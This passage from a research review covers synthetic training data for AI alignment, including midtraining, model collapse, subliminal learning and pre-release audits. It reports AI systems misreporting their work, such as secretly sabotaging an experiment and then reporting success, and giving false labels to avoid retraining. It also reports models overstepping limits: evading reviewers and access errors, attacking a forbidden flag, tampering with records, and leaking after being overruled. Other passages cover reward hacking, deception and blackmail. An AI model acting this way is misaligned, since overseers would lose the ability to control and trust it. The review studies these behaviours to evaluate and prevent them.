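Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning came close to these results alone. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach a similar rate. For Qwen3-32B, the figure was a sixtieth if the examples contained no written reasoning and a tenth if they did. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B almost never misbehaved even without the documents. The documents may therefore add little when a developer can do a lot of fine-tuning, though a harder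 test might still reveal a difference.

The agent tests in *Model Spec Midtraining* departed from the usual order of training by starting with models that had already learned to be assistants, as one of the researchers explains in the forum discussion. One reader worried that such a model might display certain traits only because it had concluded that its developers wanted it to, and the tests cannot rule this out.

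Li and colleagues also compared rules with explained rules, using three specs that shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third added more detailed rules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misbehavior. The reasons were better at preventing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the plain rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. This supports the view of Askell and colleagues that explained values generalize better than bare rules, at least for preventing policy misuse.

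### Self-fulfilling misalignment

If documents about good AIs improve a model, documents about bad AIs might make it worse, an effect Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment. As described earlier, their invented documents greatly lowered the rate of misaligned choices when they showed AIs behaving well, and slightly raised it when they showed AIs behaving badly.

The documents closely matched the test. For each of 2,671 questions, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation, chose the aligned action and had a reason for rejecting the other. On another 1,503 questions that had no documents written for them, the rate of misaligned choices still fell from 40% to 6%. This shows that the trained models had learned more than the answers to particular questions, though the new questions had the same two-choice format and covered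 similar risks.

The effect persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same SFT, followed by preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. When they used a system prompt to request helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The documents reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

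The timing of the documents made little difference. In one comparison, the fine-tuned models made misaligned choices 13% of the time when the documents had appeared throughout pretraining, and 15% of the time when about a tenth as many had appeared only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

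Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs was also less misaligned than the ordinary model after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in later training. If so, a developer gains little by removing every story about a dangerous AI.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

The models in that study were too small to work as agents, and they never went through RL. OpenAI therefore tried the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (roughly 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and similar problems. It left out safety training to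 measure the effect of the documents alone.

On the two-choice questions, as expected, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did best and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. They were smaller still on the questions for which no documents existed.

In chat tests, training a model on documents about bad AIs was usually as useful as training it on documents about good ones. The two copies of the model scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The other two were a blackmail scenario, where the documents about good AIs worked better, and a set of difficult questions about human well-being, where the documents about bad AIs did. Neither copy did worse than the one trained on no such documents.

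The agent tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. The three copies' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The copy trained on text about good AIs scored best on tests of collusion and falsified logs, and worst on a test of checking long documents.

OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets of documents helped the model learn good behavior during RL by making misalignment a more familiar subject. This would fit the odd result Tice and colleagues found after fine-tuning. OpenAI did not check whether the documents also made the model better at recognizing tests, which could improve its scores without making it safer.

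### Why the results differ

The four studies differed in nearly every part of their design.

| Study | Documents | Model | Later training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories, up to 350 million tokens | Claude models | General chat data, in one experiment also RL for harmlessness | Much less blackmail |
| Li and colleagues | A spec about self-preservation, 41 million tokens | Two open models with 32 billion parameters | Conversations that follow the spec | Far less misbehavior by agents |
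| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing between two actions, up to 5.5 billion tokens | Models with 6.9 billion parameters | General SFT and preference training | Better answers to two-choice questions |
| OpenAI | The same kind, 340 million tokens | Similar to o4-mini | RL on reasoning tasks, no safety training | Small gains near the documents, none on average for agents |

The content of the documents may explain the difference. Anthropic's researchers and Li and colleagues used documents that discussed principles for the model itself and the reasons for them. OpenAI used scenes in which various AIs picked one of two actions. The amount of text alone can't explain the difference, since Li and colleagues used the least and got some of the largest improvements.

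The two projects also differed in their later training. Li and colleagues followed their documents with demonstrations of the same spec, whereas nothing in OpenAI's later training rewarded the behavior that the documents described. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how much later training matters in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The dispatcher can follow a charter that distributes work fairly or choose the cheapest crews.

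The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, in line with the cheese experiment. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher put price first, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

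RL also weakened the effect. In a smaller model, the documents raised the share of choices that followed the charter by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 points after RL without written reasoning on the same ambiguous tasks. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's experiment, where the model could presumably still recall how the AIs in its documents had behaved.

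Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach a behavior that the fine-tuning examples never show. The charter had seven rules, and this time the fine-tuning examples covered only five. Training on documents about the charter raised the model's performance on the other two rules from 19% to 53%. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, performance rose only from 26% to 37%.

Even these gains depended partly on examples inside the documents. When the researchers replaced worked examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions of the same length, the gains shrank in both models. In a second experiment, models read about eight rules of a fictional programming language. As fine-tuning taught them four of the rules, they followed the other four less often.

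The tasks were simple and invented, and the researchers trained most models only once. They also expect AI companies to have better methods than the published ones. Still, the results imply that a developer who wants an agent to accept being replaced should train it on detailed scenes of an agent doing so, rather than rely on general statements about its character. A language model can write such scenes even though no person has lived through them.

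It may also matter whether the documents contradict something the model already believes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) wrote roughly 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on these documents, then used RL on coding problems with faulty tests to teach it to cheat. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to misbehave in other ways, and the researchers hoped the documents would prevent this.

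After training on the documents, the model expressed approval of reward hacking and defended that view in debates. But once it had learned to reward hack, it misbehaved more in other situations than a model that had not been trained on them. Runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, where higher is worse, and runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. Putting the same message in the prompt during RL did prevent the wider misconduct.

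The researchers then wrote documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, which was new to the model. After learning to cheat, the model did reason this way more. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, though they tested only one model and one old association. If a model has learned from fiction that AIs fight replacement, documents that say otherwise have to break an old association, which is harder. Anthropic's blackmail results suggest that they can still partly succeed.

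Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes applying these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on example conversations improved the model's results on all four safety tests, which were unlike the training data. Training on documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. However, the team spent many weeks without a positive result, and early versions often lost general abilities. The first models trained on the documents could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The documents that eventually worked best were based on a fuller account of the traits, which explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them.

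### Reflections throughout pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) began much earlier, inserting comments into about 10% of the documents in a pretraining collection. In each comment, the future assistant reflects in the first person on the text so far and refers to a constitution. Half of the annotated text was harmful. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

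The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some models had the comments in their training data throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and some never. All then received the same fine-tuning, in which the assistant wrote in the same voice as the comments.

Training on the comments from the start made the models follow the constitution more closely. It also reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, by 19 percentage points compared with introducing the comments only near the end. The difference was only about 4 points in smaller models trained on less text. Introducing the comments late worked at least as well for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

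Tice and colleagues found that documents introduced late in training worked almost as well as those introduced early, but they measured choices that their documents described quite directly. Early exposure may matter more for values that a model has to apply to unfamiliar problems.

The comments also had to be in the assistant's own voice. Third-person comments did little to improve how well the smaller models followed the constitution. This agrees with Baines and colleagues' finding that examples teach more than descriptions, since a first-person comment is an example of how the assistant thinks.

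The fine-tuning had to match as well. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers from existing datasets, most of the improvement on moral dilemmas disappeared. They call this requirement persona binding, because the assistant has to take on the character that the model learned in pretraining. Some knowledge carried over without demonstrations. After the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited that article 21% as often as usual. A model trained without the comments didn't cite it at all.

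Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values in every model, but those that had seen the comments from the start still showed the values more strongly than the others. Resistance to harmful requests weakened more. On one test, the share of successful attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage.

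Minder and colleagues measured their models' values by the probabilities the models assigned to prepared answers, because models this small often hedged or refused when they had to answer freely. They did not test the models as agents or train them with RL.

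## How invented examples do harm and how it shows

Invented examples can fail to teach what developers want. A model trained on examples of recovering from errors may learn to fix only the kinds of errors developers inserted, and training on near-copies of a test can improve results on that test while hiding a wider problem. Invented examples can also teach a robot poor movements, narrow the range of what a language model writes, lead it to make up facts, or pass on a bad trait of the model that wrote them. Developers can see some of this damage in the data, but some appears only when they test the trained model.

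### Successful examples that teach poorly

An example can show a successful action and still be hard to learn from. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) built an automatic teacher for a simulated robot arm. The teacher gets the exact position of every object from the simulator, chooses a grasp, and moves the arm through a planned series of points. When an attempt fails, a language model uses the log and images to revise the plan. They kept 50 successful episodes for each of 29 tasks, such as opening a drawer.

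They fine-tuned one copy of a vision-language-action model on these episodes and another on 50 human demonstrations per task, which people recorded by steering the arm remotely. Both copies had the same training budget, and the starting positions came from the same distribution. The copy trained on human demonstrations succeeded 97.7% of the time, and the copy trained on synthetic ones succeeded 56.7% of the time.

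Failed episodes could not explain the gap, because the researchers had removed them all. A lack of variety did not seem to explain it either, since the synthetic episodes varied about as much as the human ones on the ten tasks where the researchers measured this.

The teacher pushed at least one of the arm's controls close to its limit in 16% of frames, compared with 3% for people, and its movements were almost twice as jerky. The researchers limited the teacher's speed and rotation to human levels and generated the episodes again. The extreme commands disappeared, and the original model predicted the new synthetic movements about as well as human ones. But success on those ten tasks rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%, compared with 97.8% for human demonstrations, so jerky movement seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

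The rest remains unexplained. Kingetsu and colleagues suggest that the way the arm grasps objects or the shape of its path may matter. In one group of tasks, the gap was concentrated on three box-shaped objects that did not suit the teacher's grasp from above. The teacher also acts on exact positions that the student has to estimate from images. Similar mismatches between teacher and student have caused trouble in driving, but the experiments did not test the effect of this one.

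Reinforcement learning in the simulator, with a reward only for completing the task, raised the student's success rate to 96.0% despite the poor examples. The student still pushed the controls to their limits about as often as before, so it did not have to move like a person to succeed.

The synthetic episodes helped get RL started. On 57 altered versions of the tasks, a model trained on the original human demonstrations failed all 50 attempts at 27 of them. RL alone produced successes on only 10 of these 27. After fine-tuning on synthetic episodes, the model succeeded at least occasionally on all 27, and RL then raised its average across the 57 tasks to about 97%. The fine-tuning also damaged existing skills. On one task, the success rate fell from 92% to 20% before RL restored it.

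Developers can detect this kind of failure by comparing the student with its teacher. In one group of tasks, the teacher succeeded on 98% of its first attempts, but the student succeeded only 70% of the time.

### Prompts that no user would write

Similarly, a language model trained on prompts that look artificial may learn to behave well only on such prompts.

In the dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues generated, many system prompts began with "You are", and many users began with a greeting such as "Hi there". The researchers told Claude to vary these openings when it rewrote the prompts. If a scenario depended on certain information, the prompt had to explain how the model could get it, or the user had to paste it into the message. An extreme role, such as president of the United States, required an explicit instruction to role-play, because the model would not otherwise believe it. Claude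 could also judge a prompt by the model's first answer. If the model refused to take part, the scenario was probably too unrealistic.

Such habits are hard to remove. The power-grid example, which the researchers picked at random to publish, has a system prompt that begins with "As an AI assistant with expertise in cybersecurity" and a user who explains the problem in four orderly paragraphs.

There is little evidence of how much this matters. Rewriting the prompts made no clear difference on the honeypot tests, but those tests were invented too, so they might not reveal that a model behaves worse with real users. But OpenAI's training on trait scenarios improved results much less on evaluations drawn from real use than on other evaluations. Developers can check for such a gap by testing the model on real requests, with the users' permission.

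### How much synthetic data is too much

Model collapse is the decline of a model trained on its own output or that of earlier models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeating this training over several generations distorts what the models learn and gradually erases rare content. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this work and the replies to it.

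Rare behavior can disappear when one model trains on another's answers. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers shows an AI agent handing over its work willingly, and the next model trains only on 1,000 answers from the first. The probability that none of them shows the behavior is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, the next model has no example to learn from and will probably produce none for later models to learn from.

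Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original real data and adding the synthetic data to it. The error then stays within a fixed limit however many generations follow. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when each round includes too little fresh real data.

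Some of the fastest collapses may have a more mundane cause, a reused random seed. A language model chooses each token partly at random, and developers often set a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, uses the same random numbers for every prompt in a batch when the batch is given one seed. This favors the same words at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes those words more likely, and reusing the seed to generate the next round of texts favors them again.

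Liu and Han retrained a small open model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on 2,100 of its own texts in each generation. They measured diversity by dividing the number of different four-word sequences by the total number. When all prompts shared one seed that stayed the same in every generation, this fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15 after three generations. It was still 0.95 when they changed the shared seed in every generation, and above 0.99 when each prompt had its own seed. Giving each prompt its own seed also prevented the rapid loss of diversity in the other six models where it had occurred.

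It did not prevent every problem. Of the eight models tested, five still changed slowly, and three became incoherent within three generations. One of those three mostly produced strings of brackets and punctuation, but it scored high on diversity because no two strings were alike. Developers therefore need to check whether a model's text makes sense as well as whether it repeats itself.

An average score can also hide losses in particular skills. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic data and tested it on grade-school math problems. The model improved at some skills it already had, such as problems about money, and got worse at weaker ones, such as algebra. To fix this, the researchers use a model's errors to identify its weak skills, then generate problems that require them. They keep the problems on which the model gives several plausible answers, and a stronger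 model supplies the correct answers. On four reasoning tests, this raised a small Qwen model's average from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.5% for a standard method of generating synthetic data and 71.9% for human data.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out how much synthetic text to use in pretraining (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*). In larger runs, models trained on one third rewritten web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%, but this figure is approximate because the detailed search tested shares of 20% and 50% and nothing in between.

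Models trained only on textbook chapters that a model had invented from keywords did clearly worse than models trained on web pages. In small runs, the best share of these chapters in the training data was often below 5%. Pages that a 70-billion-parameter model rewrote in polished English were also less useful for training than pages that an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the same way.

Kang and colleagues measured prediction error after a single round of training, so their 30% figure is not a recommendation for teaching behavior. Invented documents about how an AI behaves are probably more like the textbooks than the rewritten pages, which is a reason to start with a small share, such as the 1% that Tice and colleagues used.

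In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) give 20% synthetic data as a safe limit for fine-tuning. They also report an early warning sign, which is that a model's confidence stops matching its accuracy before the accuracy falls. But they give two conflicting figures, 19.3% and 23.8%, for the same model's accuracy on math problems after training on 30% synthetic data, compared with 24.1% without synthetic data. If the 19.3% figure is right, accuracy had already fallen when the warning appeared.

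### Facts the model did not know

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that when models eventually learned unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning, they hallucinated more, meaning they stated more falsehoods as facts. *PRISM* (2026) cites this result as evidence that such training encourages models to sound confident about things they don't reliably know. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later studies that found the same effect in long answers and in general instruction data. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), the problem worsens as the share of new facts increases.

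A more recent experiment suggests that new facts also interfere with old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes teaching a model that Bergadena, an invented place with a name like a real city's, is in Greece. The model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it facts about meaningless labels, such as that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece, had no such effect, even when there were many of them. If the model had learned a general habit of making things up, these labels should have caused errors too.

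Realistic scenarios need believable names for companies and people, but believable names seem more likely to interfere with what the model knows about real companies and people. The risk is probably greater in synthetic documents, where the model learns to predict every word, than in a user's message, which it only has to answer. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm a few invented names in a scenario cause.

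Developers can check for damage by asking the model, before and after training, about real things that resemble the invented ones. The simplest remedy is to leave out unnecessary facts, as Anthropic does in its documents about Claude's constitution. Developers can also ask the model about each fact in advance and remove examples that depend on facts it doesn't know. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* recommends adding a small number of familiar facts late in training. If the model doesn't need to learn any new facts, freezing some of its parameters reduces hallucination without making it worse at the task. If it does, self-distillation can help by keeping its predictions close to its earlier ones as it learns.

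### Traits that spread through harmless data

Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned only on insecure computer code sometimes endorsed misogyny or rule by AI in conversations unrelated to code. One explanation is that models learn to misbehave in general more easily than they learn to misbehave in a single field.

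In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from examples that do not appear to contain it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a student model on them. The student came to prefer owls too. Students also picked up misalignment from numbers, code and reasoning written by a misaligned teacher. Later work traced the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions.

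Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied which data and training methods produce these effects. They wrote good and bad answers to four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) on each of three topics (medicine, finance and sports). They then fine-tuned open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers from one of these twelve combinations and tested them on all twelve.

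The bad behavior spread more easily to other topics than to other kinds of request. A model trained to give harmful medical advice is therefore more likely to give harmful financial advice than to write a harmful summary of a medical text. Developers who test only on the topic of their training data could miss most of the harmful behavior.

Askin and colleagues studied subliminal learning by using these misaligned models as teachers for students that started from the original, well-behaved model. The table shows how often one student, Llama-3.1-8B, gave misaligned answers after training on harmless prompts. Its teachers did so 83% of the time on average, and the original model did so 7% of the time.

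| How the student learned | Varied everyday prompts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the teacher's answers | 58% | 26% |
| Matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 72% | 32% |
| Wrote its own answers, with the teacher scoring each token | 67% | 25% |

The third method is surprising because the student never saw any text from the teacher. For the first two methods, the researchers used another model to remove misaligned answers to the everyday prompts. Filtering the student's own answers in the third method made no difference either. In another test, the student matched the teacher's probabilities on reference solutions to math problems. The teacher had not written these solutions, but the student still gave misaligned answers 22% of the time.

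These teachers were far worse than any model a developer would knowingly use, and each student started from the same model as its teacher. Flaws may transfer less if they are milder or if the student starts from a different model. But developers often have a model write demonstrations for another version of itself, and a judge that reads only the demonstrations could miss the teacher's flaws. So developers should test the teacher for misbehavior before using it, then test the student on several kinds of request.

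The misalignment was easier to undo than to cause. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any of the twelve combinations brought its rate of misaligned answers close to zero. Training with a well-behaved teacher also returned the rate to roughly that of the original model.

### Auditing one dataset

Suppose a developer has 10,000 model-written conversations in which an AI agent learns that another system will replace it and hands over its work. Published experiments show what to look for in such a dataset.

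The developer first deletes exact copies. Liu and Han checked the data released with a peer-reviewed study of model collapse and found that in one round of training, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times. The study's script had sent 64 identical prompts at a time with a single seed, which would produce about that many copies. If 8,000 conversations remain after the copies are deleted, the developer then looks for less obvious repetition in a sample of 800 by dividing the number of distinct four-word sequences by the total number. Later checks should use samples of the same size and similar length, because more text repeats more phrases.

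The developer next checks for tell-tale phrases. In Liu and Han's tests, at most 0.3% of texts began with the same three words as another when each prompt had its own seed, compared with 6 to 9% when five of the models used a shared seed. Those texts continued different Wikipedia passages. Answers to similar scenarios will share more openings, so the developer compares them with human replies to similar messages. If 1,200 of the 8,000 answers, or 15%, begin with "I understand the decision" and the human replies hardly ever do, the developer rewrites those answers, because Kim and Kim showed that one repeated opening can change when a model refuses. The developer then counts again, in case the rewriting has replaced one stock phrase with another.

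To find wrong labels, the developer has people check whether each answer in a random sample fits its own scenario, not just the general type of scenario. Tambwekar, DeCastro and colleagues (2026), in *On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-Set Embodied Assistance*, generated examples for an AI coach in the cooking game Overcooked. They gave simulated players faults, such as not noticing that a pot was full, and had GPT-4o write advice for each fault. They kept advice that passed at least four of five checks by GPT-4o, then assigned it at random to games in which the player had that fault. This procedure didn't ensure that the fault had affected that game, so a player who never filled a pot could have received advice about full pots.

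Suppose the reviewers find 14 wrong answers among 200 conversations, or 7%. The true rate is probably between 4 and 11%. In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, contradictory examples undid most of the effect of training on documents when they made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data. The developer therefore checks and corrects the whole dataset, then draws a new sample. If 150 randomly chosen conversations contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2%.

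The developer measures the dataset's share of the training mix in tokens, because conversations vary in length. If 7,000 conversations remain and average 1,000 tokens each, they contain 7 million tokens. If the mix also has 133 million tokens of other data, the conversations make up 5% of it. Their share rises to about 14% if training goes through them three times and the other data once.

Finally, the developer trains a control model from the same starting point for the same number of steps, replacing the conversations with more of the other data. Suppose the original model resists replacement in 20% of 400 new scenarios, the control in 15%, and the model trained on the conversations in 8%. The conversations then account for about 7 of the 12 percentage points of improvement, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Without a control, Gao and colleagues would have credited their distorted-route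 data with gains that came mostly from additional training.

Each addition to the examples needs its own control. When Tambwekar and colleagues added model-written reasoning, the coach's score on new recipes rose from 0 to 9%, but its score on unfamiliar faults fell from 34% to 18%. The developer should also compare the two models on everyday requests, questions about real companies, and other kinds of advice, since the conversations may have made those answers worse even if the agent now accepts being replaced.

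## Checking transfer before release

A comparison with a control model shows whether new examples improved behavior in the developer's own scenarios. The developer also needs to know whether the behavior will transfer to settings unlike the training data, especially real use. Tests close to real use are the best guide to how a model usually behaves, but they seldom include the rare situation the new examples were meant to address. Invented tests can include it thousands of times, but a model may act differently in them than in real use.

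### From recorded drives to an empty driver's seat

Developers of self-driving cars usually start with tests that can't hurt anyone and move step by step toward real traffic.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | How the policy's plans compare with recorded driving, over millions of frames | How the policy deals with the results of its own actions |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether it recovers from its own mistakes, even dangerous ones | Whether real cameras, tires and people would lead to the same result |
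| Closed course | Whether a real car can carry out the maneuver | How the car handles events that nobody thought to stage |
| Public roads with a safety driver | How often the car needs help in ordinary traffic | How a situation would have ended if the driver had not taken over |
| Limited driverless service | How the car copes with nobody there to rescue it | How it would drive in other places and conditions |

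A system can score well in log replay and still drive poorly, as the LaWanle study found with ordinary turns. The less realistic a simulation's traffic and physics are, the less informative it is.

Recovery skills are especially hard to test on public roads. When the car drifts toward another lane, a careful safety driver takes the wheel, which ends the test just as the recovery should begin. Engineers can load the same moment into a simulator and let the policy continue, but then the result again depends on the simulator's accuracy. On a closed course they can let the car finish the recovery, but they need to know which mistakes to stage.

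A driverless service has no safety driver to stop a car's mistakes. The company can reduce the risk by limiting the area, the weather and the number of cars, but the cars then encounter fewer unusual situations. Waymo's mistakes around school buses happened in driverless service.

### New scenarios for a language model

The simplest way to test transfer in a language model is to use scenarios unlike its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests that the company built after the model finished training. Both begin just after the model has encountered a restriction while doing office work. In one, a second model that reviews risky commands has rejected a command. In the other, the tested model has received a warning or an access error. The tested model fails if it tries to get around the restriction.

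A third test uses ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI picked the hardest problems and hid a second flag that was easier to get in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. The model's training had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, but OpenAI had not built training scenarios to match this test. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, with both reasoning at maximum length.

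| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the forbidden flag | 55% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra evidently respected restrictions in tasks it had not trained on, though not every kind of restriction. The developer can use the 19% result to decide where to look next. The zeros are harder to interpret, and OpenAI warns that they do not prove the model would respect every real-world limit.

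### Audits in invented workplaces

A fixed set of scenarios covers only the failures that somebody thought of. In an automated audit, another model plays the user, the colleagues and the computer systems, and adapts to what the tested model does. In a summer 2026 study, Lynch and colleagues used an auditing program called Petri to place 14 models from six developers in simulated deployments, which are detailed imitations of a job with files, messages and a history. The researchers read the transcripts and reported four kinds of failure.

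One was covert sabotage. In the scenario where an experiment would remove a model's ability to report on itself, the Claude models interfered openly or not at all, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often interfered in secret. In one case it made sure the training run had no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions.

Models also helped with fraud. A company founder asked an AI agent to send investors a notice with a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, then to remove a $35,000 payment to himself from a company file. GPT-5.5 did both in one run. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it helped, then used the founder's laptop to tell the lawyer what it had found. It later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Under OpenAI's model spec, a model should refuse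 in such a case, so both the help and the secret warning were failures.

In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believed its company was publishing a misleading safety result. It objected internally, and leadership reviewed the objection and told it to drop the matter. Later it tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, Claude gave evidence to a frightened employee and helped her word a harmless-sounding question for researchers at other companies.

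The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in the most clear-cut failure in each of these three scenarios. In the last scenario, the researchers counted only leaks by the model itself, because they had no reliable way to score coaching of an employee.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Tampered with company records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
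| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

These figures do not rank the models, because the researchers refined each scenario on only some of them.

The remaining failure affects audits themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 had to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused a request on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "noncompliant". When the prompt said that developers would train future models against behavior labeled "noncompliant", Opus gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt said that they would train against behavior labeled "compliant", the rate fell to 3%. Under the first prompt, a stricter definition of compliance lowered the rate from 74%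 to 7%.

Petri's auditor had the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the auditor, had to label the model it had just tested, and it gave the wrong label in all 10 runs where an accurate one would have led to retraining. GPT-5.4 made no such errors, but the cases involved values that Claude models hold strongly, and other models might distort their labels for other reasons. Developers can reduce the risk by not telling the judge how they will use its labels and by checking a sample of the labels themselves.

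Recent Claude models had perfect scores on the older blackmail evaluation but still failed in some of these new ways. The sabotage, the false labels and the coaching all began with a moral objection. Training a model to care more about ethics could therefore make these failures more common, unless the training also teaches the model what to do after someone overrules it.

### Replaying real conversations

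Developers can make a test more realistic by starting from what users actually wrote. OpenAI's production deception test, which OpenAI used in its experiment with documents about good and bad AIs, works in three steps:

1. OpenAI removes identifying details from ChatGPT conversations and selects those in which models reliably deceive the user when they rewrite the last reply.
2. The tested model receives each conversation up to that point and writes a new last reply.
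3. A second model reads the tested model's written reasoning and looks for deception.

Suppose a user asks the model to check a price on a website that the model can't open. If the model replies that it has checked, the reply alone doesn't show whether it was confused or lying, but its reasoning might show that it knew the page hadn't loaded. The test works only if the model writes this knowledge down. Because OpenAI selects conversations that provoke deception, the measured rate of deception is useful for comparing models but far higher than in ordinary use.

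A random sample of conversations can estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed the next reply in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They predicted from the results how often each new model would misbehave, then compared the predictions with real traffic after its release.

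Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. Replaying was less useful when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no more accurate on average.

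The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and ChatGPT. The researchers estimate that if the software had matched ChatGPT exactly, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

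Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and an untested model shouldn't act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate these systems' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A judge saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the imitating model had no extra information, the judge picked the wrong run 12% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model could consult the original run, the code as it was then, past responses and read-only network services.

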